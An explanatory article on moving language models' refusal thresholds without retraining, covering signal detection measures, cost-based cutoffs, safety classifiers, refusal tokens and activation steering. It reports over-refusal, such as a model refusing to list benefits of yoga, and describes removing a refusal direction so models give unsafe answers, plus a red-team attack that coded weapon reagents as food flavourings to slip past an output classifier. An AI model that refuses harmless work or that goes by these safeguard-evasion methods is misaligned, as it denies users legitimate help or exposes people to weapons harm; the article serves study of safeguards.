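# Adjusting refusal thresholds in language models without weight updates

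## Refusal as a decision with a threshold

A refusal threshold is the level of apparent harm at which a language model declines a request rather than answering it. Developers set it during training, mostly indirectly. People who later deploy the model may find the threshold too high or too low for their use. For example, a poisons helpline needs plain answers about lethal doses, but a homework tool for children doesn't. Retraining can move the threshold, but it takes time and money, and customers who can reach a model only through its developer's servers often can't retrain it. Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the system around it, the text it receives, or how its calculations run.

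### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how training sets them. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage of text but has not yet been trained to decline anything. Post-training then refines the base model by training it further on chosen examples or rewarding outputs that people prefer.

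Refusal comes mostly from post-training. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, and on ordinary requests paired with helpful replies. The model learns its refusal threshold from these examples, not from a number that developers set, and details of wording can shift it. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared several forms of refusal in the training data. Models trained on refusals that gave only a reason, without a flat statement of refusal, answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

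A model's weights normally don't change after training. To produce a reply, software wraps the user's request in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. A system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, often comes before the request. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

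A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed during the adjustment, which rules out fine-tuning and editing the weights by hand. Its replies can still be changed in many ways, because they also depend on the input and on how the model is run. For example, the same weights can yield a refusal under one system prompt and an answer under another.

### Two errors

A false refusal, which many papers call over-refusal, occurs when a model refuses a harmless request. A false compliance occurs when it answers a request it should have refused. OR-Bench, a public collection of test requests, can be used to test for both errors. It includes 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful requests.

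Counting these errors requires a rule for what a refusal is, and papers use different rules. *Refuse without Refusal* counts a reply as a refusal if it does not provide the requested information, and as compliance if it attempts to address the user's intent through explanation or a hypothetical scenario. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) sorts replies into six types and does not count a clarifying question or an offer of safer help as a refusal. A reported refusal rate therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, and rates from two papers may not be comparable.

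Even with one rule, a single refusal rate can mislead. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measured refusals on both parts of OR-Bench for a range of open models that accept text and images. With text alone, Google's Gemma-3-12B refused 76.9% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct refused 96.9% and 50.3%. Qwen looks much safer on the harmful requests alone, but its higher rate there could reflect a better ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or just a greater readiness to refuse anything that sounds risky.

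### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates those two explanations. According to Wixted's *Signal Detection Theory* (2026), it took its modern form in the early 1950s, when work in statistics converged with psychologists' studies of perception. The theory applies whenever someone must sort cases into two kinds using noisy evidence, as jurors do. Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) cites research in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict but not how well they could tell the guilty from the innocent.

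The theory assumes that each case produces a score, and that the answer is "yes" when the score exceeds a threshold. For refusal, "yes" means refuse, and the score rises with the evidence for refusing. Some systems compute such a score explicitly. An ordinary chat model does not, so the score is a modelling assumption. Researchers observe only the refusals and infer from them where the scores and the threshold lie.

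Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. A chemistry student's question can outscore a carefully disguised request for a weapon. Two rates describe what a given threshold does:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.
- The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

False refusals occur at the rate FA and false compliances at the rate 1 − H. The pair (H, FA) is the operating point.

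Two more quantities are calculated from this pair using the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The first, d' ("d-prime"), is the sensitivity, measured as the distance between the average harmful and average harmless scores in standard deviations. A model with d' = 0 refuses both kinds of request equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, which locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the threshold lies below the midpoint and the model leans towards refusing. A refusal rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing.

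### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 0.5. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. The harmful mean is 1.5 standard deviations above the threshold, so the model refuses 93.3% of harmful requests. The harmless mean is 0.5 standard deviations below it, so the model also refuses 30.9% of harmless requests. These distances give d' = 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and c = −(1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5.

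Other thresholds give other operating points:

| Threshold | Harmful refused (H) | Harmless refused (FA) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 |
| 2.33 | about 37% | about 1% | 2 | 1.33 |

For any threshold t, z(H) = 2 − t and z(FA) = −t. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) cancels t, so d' is always 2. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives c = t − 1, so c changes by the same amount as the threshold.

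Accuracy alone does not separate sensitivity from threshold. Wixted illustrates this with two participants in a memory test who both have d' = 2 and differ only in how readily they call a face familiar. Their scores match the rows for thresholds 0 and 1. Given equal numbers of old and new faces, one gets 74% right and the other 84%, and most readers would wrongly conclude that the second has the better memory.

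The last row matters most for a deployed product, where harmful requests are usually rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a model with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse about 933 of them, along with some 30,500 harmless ones, which few operators would tolerate. At 2.33 the false refusals drop to about 980, but the model answers roughly 630 of the harmful requests. Refusing 90% of harmful requests and only 1% of harmless ones would require a d' of about 3.6, and no threshold can achieve both rates when d' is 2.

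Applying the formulas to the figures from Zhang and colleagues gives a d' of about 2.4 and a c of about 0.5 for Gemma-3-12B, and a d' of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Qwen refuses more of the harmful requests in this set but separates them from the harmless ones less well. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking both have a d' of about 2.1, so they differ mainly in threshold. The 32B Qwen model refused 97.1% of harmful and 40.6% of harmless requests, while Kimi refused 71.0% and 5.8%.

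These values depend on both the model and the requests used to test it. Gupta and Tanwisuth caution that harder requests lower d' for every model. They add that d' measures refusal behaviour, not recognition of harm, since a model might recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway.

### The ROC curve and AUROC

Plotting H against FA for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the worked example, each of the table's four rows is a point on this curve. Changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve. Better discrimination shifts the whole curve towards the corner where the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one.

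The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises the curve in one number that does not depend on any threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the worked example, the difference between two such scores has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Yet the same system catches only 37% of harmful requests when the operator limits false refusals to 1%, so a good AUROC by itself is weak evidence that a usable threshold exists.

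d' stays the same as the threshold moves if both sets of scores follow normal curves and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov question the equal-spread assumption in particular. Suppose the harmful scores in the example had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. The formula would then give a d' of 1.25 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 2.17 at a threshold of 2.33. The model would seem much better at telling requests apart at the higher threshold, even though only the threshold had changed.

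This worry is realistic. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) examined the scores that three language models assigned to their own answers to factual questions, and found unequal spreads in every condition. The most unequal came close to the two-to-one ratio just described. The ratio may not carry over to refusal, since the models were answering trivia. Still, small changes in d' are suspect when they accompany large changes in c. Researchers who have the full set of scores can avoid the problem by computing AUROC directly, but refusals alone give them only one operating point per condition, which is too few to test the assumption of equal spreads.

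### Where the threshold can move

Without any training, an operator can shift the balance between refusing and answering in four places:

- A filter around the model scores the request or the reply and blocks whatever exceeds a cutoff, which the operator can change at will.
- The prompt can tell the model to be stricter or more lenient.
- At the choice of the next token, software can raise or lower the probability of the words that typically open a refusal, or refuse when that probability exceeds a set level.
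- In the hidden states, the intermediate results of the model's computation, software can add or remove a component linked to refusal while the model runs.

The filter's cutoff and the set level for the probability of a refusal are literal thresholds, and changing either one leaves the underlying scores the same. The other changes may also affect the scores. Cacioli tested one of them, temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. If temperature acted purely as a threshold, raising it should have shifted c and left AUROC alone. Both changed, and AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures even as the share of correct answers fell. AUROC rose because higher temperatures changed which answers the model produced and spread their scores further apart, not because the model had gained knowledge.

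### Hidden states, probes and the refusal direction

A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses attention to add information from earlier tokens, and adds the output of a small network that processes each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Any information that leads the model to refuse one request and answer another has to pass through these hidden states.

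A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers fit the coefficients on labelled examples without changing the model's weights. If a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests, the hidden states contain the relevant information, but the model may not use it when it refuses.

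Researchers have to intervene on a model's hidden states to test whether it uses the information in them. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Most later work on the subject starts from their result. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and token position, they took the difference between the average harmful and average harmless states as a candidate direction. They kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation examples, both at suppressing refusals when removed and at causing them when added.

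To remove the direction, Arditi and colleagues subtracted each hidden state's component along it, at every layer and every token. If x is the hidden state and r is the direction scaled to length 1, the new state is x − (r·x)r. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but afterward they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. For the opposite test, the researchers added the unscaled difference at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

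In the ideal case, the number r·x can serve as a score for each request. Adding a constant to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that constant, so refusal rates alone cannot distinguish the two. Real models may depart from this ideal because the layers after the intervention do more than add numbers and compare the result with a threshold.

Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and warned that it might not extend to larger or proprietary models. Their contrast also mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the harmful instructions were also likely to be refused. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews later work that separates the two. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts built to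 defeat refusal) suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived 11 directions from different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds and replies to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The researchers then used these directions for steering, which means adding or removing such a vector while the model runs. Although the directions differed clearly from one another, adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, as they would if a threshold had moved.

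### Three views

One view is that the refusal threshold should be set outside the model, on an explicit score that an operator can inspect, test on labelled examples and reset without changing how the model answers. Another is that the adjustment should be made inside the model, in its hidden states, because they already contain the information behind a refusal and the change can depend on the request. A more sceptical view is that moving a threshold mainly trades false refusals for false compliances, so a model that confuses harmful requests with harmless ones needs to distinguish them better rather than use a different cutoff.

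## The case for setting the threshold outside the model

A poisons helpline and a homework tool could run the same model, agree on how likely a request is to be harmful, and still be right to treat it differently. A false refusal could endanger a patient at the helpline but would only delay a pupil by a few minutes. The right cutoff depends on how serious each kind of error is, and a model's developer can't know that for every customer. People who favour an external threshold therefore want one component to estimate the probability of harm and the deployer, meaning whoever builds a product on the model, to choose the cutoff.

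An external cutoff is also easy to test and reverse. In the worked example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 changes the outcome only for requests that score between those values, about 15% of the harmless ones and 9% of the harmful ones. The deployer can find these requests in the logs, read them, and restore the old number if the change looks wrong. Retraining, by contrast, could alter the reply to any request.

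### From costs to a cutoff

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FR the cost of a false refusal and C_FC the cost of a false compliance, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FC. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

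p × C_FC > (1 − p) × C_FR

which rearranges to

p > C_FR / (C_FR + C_FC)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. When only errors have costs, the cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Equal costs give a cutoff of 50%. If a false compliance costs 99 times as much as a false refusal, the cutoff is 1%, and the system should refuse even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that reasonably declines a large card payment although it is probably legitimate. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to choose which computer security alerts to escalate.

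Bayes' rule converts the scores in the worked example into probabilities. At a score of x, the harmful curve is e^(2x − 2) times as high as the harmless one. If 1% of requests are harmful, the odds of harm are 1 to 99 before seeing the score and e^(2x − 2)/99 afterwards. If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system should refuse when these odds exceed 1/99, which happens when x is greater than 1. At this cutoff, it refuses 84.1% of harmful requests and 15.9% of harmless ones.

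Other cost ratios give very different cutoffs for the same scores:

| Cost of a false compliance, in false refusals | Cutoff on p | Cutoff on the score | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −0.16 | 98% | 56% |

If one missed harmful request counts as much as 99 false refusals, the errors on 100,000 requests at the best threshold are equivalent to about 31,400 false refusals. The total would rise to about 37,200 at a threshold of 0.5, about 63,300 at 2.33, and 99,000 if the model refused everything or nothing. Even at the best threshold, about 95% of the refused requests are harmless. The rule finds the point on the ROC curve with the lowest total but can't improve the curve.

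Elkan's advice supports separating the estimate from the decision. Developers often make a classifier more cautious by changing the mix of examples in its training data. Elkan argues that this has little effect for several standard methods. He recommends training on the data as they are and accounting for the harm of each kind of error afterwards.

A filter's risk estimate has to suit the deployment, because a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests will overstate the risk where harmful requests are rare. Elkan's correction, which assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests has changed, turns a 50% estimate from such a filter into 1% in a product where 1% of requests are harmful. Some classifiers rank cases well but give poor probabilities, and for one such family Elkan suggests finding the cutoff by experiment.

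Anthropic reasoned in a similar way about its Claude Fable 5 model, though it published no figures for the harm caused by each kind of error. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the filters at launch blocked almost all biology queries. The company expected many false alarms but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It also made false alarms less harmful by sending blocked queries to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. If this fallback made a false alarm one-fifth as harmful, the 1% cutoff above would fall to 0.2%. Anthropic also offered the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. In August 2026 it retrained the biology filter, which reduced fallbacks by about 85%, but this improved the filter itself rather than only changing its cutoff.

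### A threshold on a refusal token

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a chat model to produce its own explicit score. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals, and about 1,000 answers to questions resembling the refused ones. Every refusal in the training data began with a refusal token, and every other reply with a respond token.

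After this training, the model computes a probability for the refusal token before it writes anything. If that probability is higher than a threshold, T, software emits the refusal token, and the model usually goes on to refuse. The fine-tuning changes the weights once. After that, whoever controls the choice of tokens can change T as often as they like without retraining the model.

A second version had five refusal tokens for different reasons to decline, such as safety, missing information, or a question that treats the model as a person. Jain and colleagues tested it on 1,000 queries that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. They added up the probabilities of the five tokens, refused when the sum exceeded a threshold T, and tried values of T from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 worked best, raising the F1 score from 0.938 under ordinary sampling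 to 0.946. F1 combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of queries needing refusal that the model refused, and a perfect score is 1.

This gain is small and may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose T on the same queries they used to measure it. Training mattered more, since a model trained on the same examples without any special tokens scored 0.918.

The case for the method is stronger when different kinds of refusal have separate thresholds. Jain and colleagues set T to 0.1 for only two of the five refusal tokens, those for questions that treat the model as a person and for questions with no definite answer. Refusals rose from 85.2% to 90.1% for the first kind of question and from 85.6% to 93.6% for the second, while refusals of answerable queries rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. With a single token for all refusals, the same threshold raised refusals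 of answerable queries from 13.3% to 22.8%.

The threshold T does not control every refusal, because the model can still decline in ordinary words. The researchers also tested the model on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Switching off the single refusal token entirely cut refusals from 90.5% to 63.5% of the unsafe prompts and from 16.4% to 5.6% of the safe ones. A deployer who wanted still fewer refusals would need another method.

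A deployer also can't use the token's probability directly in the cost rule. Across thresholds, the refusal rate it predicted differed from the actual rate by 0.27 on average, and rescaling the probabilities reduced the gap only to 0.23. The deployer would have to choose T by testing, as Elkan suggests for classifiers with inaccurate probabilities.

### Settings for customers

Google gives customers a simpler control when they use its Gemini models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to Google's servers. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers, lists filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. Google builds the classifiers behind them. These rate the probability that a request or reply is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. For each category, the customer can turn the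 filter off or choose one of three thresholds:

- Block only content with a high probability of being unsafe.
- Block medium and high.
- Block low, medium and high.

A video game maker that sets thresholds outside the model could allow more violent dialogue while still filtering hate speech strictly. It needs no training data or access to the model, and it can undo the change by editing one line of code.

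Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* says that customers cannot turn off protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. A provider might insist on this because the cost rule gives the right cutoff only if the person applying it counts everyone's losses. A deployer loses customers when its product refuses too much, but a false compliance may harm strangers, so a deployer who considers only its own losses will set the cutoff too high.

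By default, the adjustable filters act on the probability of harm, not its severity. Google points out that "The robot punched me" might receive a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second worse. Under the cost rule, a more severe harm raises C_FC, which lowers the cutoff. A single probability cutoff for a whole category will therefore be too strict for mild cases or too lenient for severe ones.

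Google's cloud platform partly solves this. It returns separate scores for probability and severity, each between 0 and 1, and Google's *SafetySetting* lets customers choose the blocking method. Customers can also disable automatic blocking, keep the ratings, and apply their own rule.

The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models' own behaviour adequate for most uses. These filters only block content, so they can add refusals but can't remove those the model learned in training. They would be little help to a poisons helpline whose model is too cautious.

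### Whether a filter has enough information

A more basic objection is that a filter may have less information than the model it protects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited this gap in an earlier Anthropic system, which had one classifier for requests and another that read only the replies. Attackers told the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings. The model could follow the code because it had received the instruction, but the second classifier received only the reply, which looked innocent.

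Giving the filter more context can help. Anthropic replaced its pair of classifiers with a single one that reads the reply alongside the request. Paid testers then tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one. The new rate is less than half the old one, but it is based on only two attacks.

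The filter can also use the model's own hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. To make the comparison fair, they set each one's cutoff so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and nearly as many as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

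Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone. The probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which suggests that the hidden states contained information the separate classifiers had missed. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Anthropic's production system uses both:

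1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reply, the probe keeps scoring the exchange. It averages over recent tokens so that a single odd one won't trigger it.
2. If the score passes a first cutoff, software sends the exchange to a separate classifier.
3. The software combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe, and uses the result to decide whether to block the exchange.

Once Anthropic has trained the probe and the classifier, it can move the cutoffs without retraining either. The first cutoff can be low, because crossing it uses some computation but doesn't cause a refusal.

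For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false refusal rate was probably no higher than 0.05%. Testers found one high-risk attack in about 198,000 attempts.

Instead of using the cost rule, a developer can choose a cutoff by setting a target refusal rate for ordinary traffic, such as 0.1%. The number of false compliances then depends on the quality of the classifier. The refusal rate may also differ on traffic that wasn't used to set the cutoff. Anthropic set the two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of its own traffic.

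These low rates may not carry over to other kinds of harm, because few ordinary conversations look like requests for weapons of mass destruction. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) tested a detector on a model that accepts text and images. The detector reads the internal scores that route each token to different parts of the network. At a range of thresholds, it separated most kinds of unsafe request from safe ones fairly easily, but one kind overlapped much more with safe requests. Moving the threshold mainly changed how many of these difficult requests got through and how many safe requests were wrongly refused.

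### Checking the first reply

A system that sees the model's first reply can do something a blocking filter can't, which is ask for another. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, built one for three small open models and designed it to leave the reply alone unless there was strong evidence against it:

1. The model replies, and a text detector labels the reply as a refusal or an answer.
2. Fixed rules search the request for clear patterns. A match gives a score of 0.05 for harmless or 0.95 for harmful.
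3. If no rule matches, a probe scores the model's final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt. When that hidden state is too unlike the probe's training examples, the system keeps the first reply.
4. Otherwise, the system compares the score with two thresholds. If the model answered and the score reaches the upper threshold, a fixed refusal replaces the answer. If the model refused and the score is at or below the lower threshold, the model tries again with added guidance. In all other cases the first reply stands.

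The probe is the only trained part. Chang and colleagues fitted one for each model on 1,188 labelled prompts, then used 175 more to turn its output into a score between 0 and 1. They used another 175 to set the two thresholds by conformal calibration, which chooses cutoffs from labelled examples to limit the error rate. The thresholds were 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.57 and 0.70 for Qwen3-4B. A deployer could later move them without refitting the probe.

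The table gives refusal rates before and after adding RISA. Higher is better in the first three columns of results, and lower is better in the last two.

| Model | XSTest, harmful | HarmBench, harmful | Do-Not-Answer, harmful | OR-Bench, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81% → 93% | 68% → 90% | 63% → 86% | 26% → 24% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% → 96% | 67% → 98% | 50% → 94% | 4% → 8% | 4% → 14% |
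| Qwen3-4B | 78% → 93% | 77% → 95% | 55% → 92% | 55% → 46% | 7% → 13% |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose in all nine comparisons, but the rise didn't always prevent much harm. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama's refusals went from 50% to 94%, while the share of replies that two automated judges rated unsafe fell only from 3% to about zero. Most of the new refusals replaced replies that were already safe. The benefit was clearer on HarmBench, where Llama's unsafe replies fell from 29% to 2%.

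On harmless prompts, Chang and colleagues found two statistically significant changes after correcting for the number of comparisons. Qwen3-4B improved on OR-Bench, and Llama got worse on XSTest. Calculated with the earlier formulas, c fell by 0.4 to 0.8 on XSTest and d' rose by 0.2 to 0.5. Each group had only 100 prompts, so the random error in each d' is about 0.2 to 0.3. On this set, RISA clearly made the models more likely to refuse, and it may also have helped them tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

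Better discrimination by the filter would not be surprising, because the probes had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the test prompts. Qwen3-4B refused more than half of the harmless OR-Bench prompts even though its hidden states largely distinguished them from harmful ones. Here the filter could use information in the hidden states that the model's refusals reflected poorly.

With that information, the system can turn an answer into a refusal more easily than it can turn a refusal into an answer. It can always substitute a fixed refusal, but a model asked to try again may refuse again. On OR-Bench, the system asked Qwen3-4B to retry 84 of the 107 harmless prompts the model had first refused. When Chang and colleagues tested these second attempts on their own, the false refusal rate fell from 55% to 45%, or by about 20 prompts out of 200, so only about a quarter of the second attempts produced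 an answer.

Raising the upper threshold did little to reduce false refusals either. When Chang and colleagues raised it from 0.70 to 0.95 in a separate test, Llama's refusals on Do-Not-Answer fell from 93% to 76%, but its false refusals on OR-Bench fell only from 8% to 5%.

The system had small side effects. It changed no answers on a set of school mathematics problems, lowered accuracy on science and technology questions by at most 0.8 percentage points, and increased average generation time by no more than 10%.

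RISA and Anthropic's probes both need access to hidden states, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. They also tie the filter to one model, so each new model needs its own probe. Updating a model can also change the error rates of an old probe and cutoff. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines this problem.

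## The case for moving the threshold inside the model

A filter can block a model's answer, but it can't provide one when the model refuses. A poisons helpline with an over-cautious model could ask it to try again, but in Chang and colleagues' test, second attempts usually failed.

Advocates of internal methods would instead change the computation that produces the refusal. Before a model writes "I can't help with that", its hidden states differ from those for a request it would answer, and Arditi and colleagues showed that altering these states changes the reply. An external filter estimates harm separately, and its estimate may differ from the model's. An internal change alters the states that the model's refusals depend on, so it can remove refusals as well as add them. It can also vary with the request, and it ends when the software stops applying it. The helpline and the homework tool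 could use the same weights with different interventions.

These methods need access to the hidden states, or at least to the probability of every possible next token. Anyone with this access can also use it to weaken the model's safeguards.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Adding a refusal vector to every request makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, avoid this by testing each request first. Their method, known as CAST, uses a condition vector, c, which picks out a class of requests, and a behaviour vector, v, which induces refusal. It changes a hidden state h to

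h' = h + f(s) × α × v

Here α is the strength of the steering, and s is the cosine similarity between the hidden state h and its projection onto the condition vector c, which measures how much of h lies along c. The function f equals 1 if s passes a cutoff, θ, and 0 otherwise. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a squashing function to the projection before comparing it with h. Like a filter's threshold, θ is applied to a score, but this score comes from the model's own hidden states.

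Setting up the method takes four steps:

1. To find v, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies. They recorded the hidden states and took the direction along which these varied most.
2. They found c in a similar way from 4,050 harmful prompts and the same number of ordinary instructions.
3. A grid search tried combinations of layer and cutoff, and kept the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. It also chose whether steering should start above or below the cutoff, because layers differ in how they represent the condition.
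4. The researchers chose the strength, and the layers at which to add v, by hand.

The software checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, the software adds v at the chosen layers for every token of the reply.

The resulting settings differ greatly between models. For Hermes 2 Pro, the check is at layer 7, steering starts when s is below 0.048, and the strength is 1.7. For Zephyr, the check is at layer 2 and steering starts when s is above 0.558. For Danube 3, the strength is 26. A deployer who switched models would have to repeat the search.

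Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful questions from the Sorry-Bench benchmark and 500 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always on | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always on | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 | 100 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 2 |
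| Danube 3 4B | 46 | 77 | 70 | 1 | 46 | 2 |
| OLMo 7B | 53 | 93 | 86 | 5 | 90 | 6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 36 | 99 | 88 | 0 | 95 | 7 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19 | 98 | 83 | 1 | 92 | 2 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 26 | 99 | 83 | 2 | 99 | 3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 81 | 84 | 87 | 3 | 81 | 3 |

For Hermes 2 Pro, these rates give a d' of about 1.5 without steering, 0.7 with the vector always on, and 2.9 with CAST. Besides moving a threshold, the condition therefore used information in the hidden states that had little effect on the model's refusals without steering.

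The test was fairly easy, though. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and weren't chosen to sound risky. The harmful training prompts were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench questions, so they probably resembled the test questions closely. The scoring also treated any reply with a word such as "illegal" or "harm" as a refusal, which would include some answers that merely carried a warning. Lee and colleagues did not report whether steering affected the models' general ability.

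A deployer can also build condition vectors for topics and combine them, for example to refuse requests for legal opinions or hate speech. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic, which might suit a health assistant. In tests, this restriction worked better for topics that differ clearly from the rest. A model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

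Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, found a similar benefit from making the steering conditional in models that accept images and text. They kept the base model frozen and trained a small separate network to alter its hidden states so that the model would answer questions on some subjects and refuse the rest. Adding a gate to limit the steering cut the refusal rate for questions on permitted subjects from 97.0% to 0.5%, while the rate for other questions stayed at 95.0%.

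Yang and colleagues argue that CAST depends on a model's existing safety training, which may be too weak to yield a usable refusal vector. To fix this, they append a ready-made refusal to each training example. Lee and colleagues also used ready-made refusals to build their behaviour vector, which seems to weaken the objection.

### Removing a false-refusal vector

CAST mostly adds missing refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, worked on the helpline's problem, which is to remove false refusals and keep the justified ones. They calculated a refusal direction, r, in the same way as Arditi and colleagues, and a second vector for false refusals:

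w = average hidden state for risky-sounding harmless requests − average hidden state for ordinary harmless requests

A risky-sounding harmless request might ask how to kill a Python process, meaning a running computer program. Removing w with Arditi and colleagues' formula did not work on its own, because w overlapped with r. On Llama 2 7B, removing w got the model to answer every risky-sounding harmless request in the test, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted some of the overlap first, with r scaled to length 1:

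w' = w − λ(r·w)r

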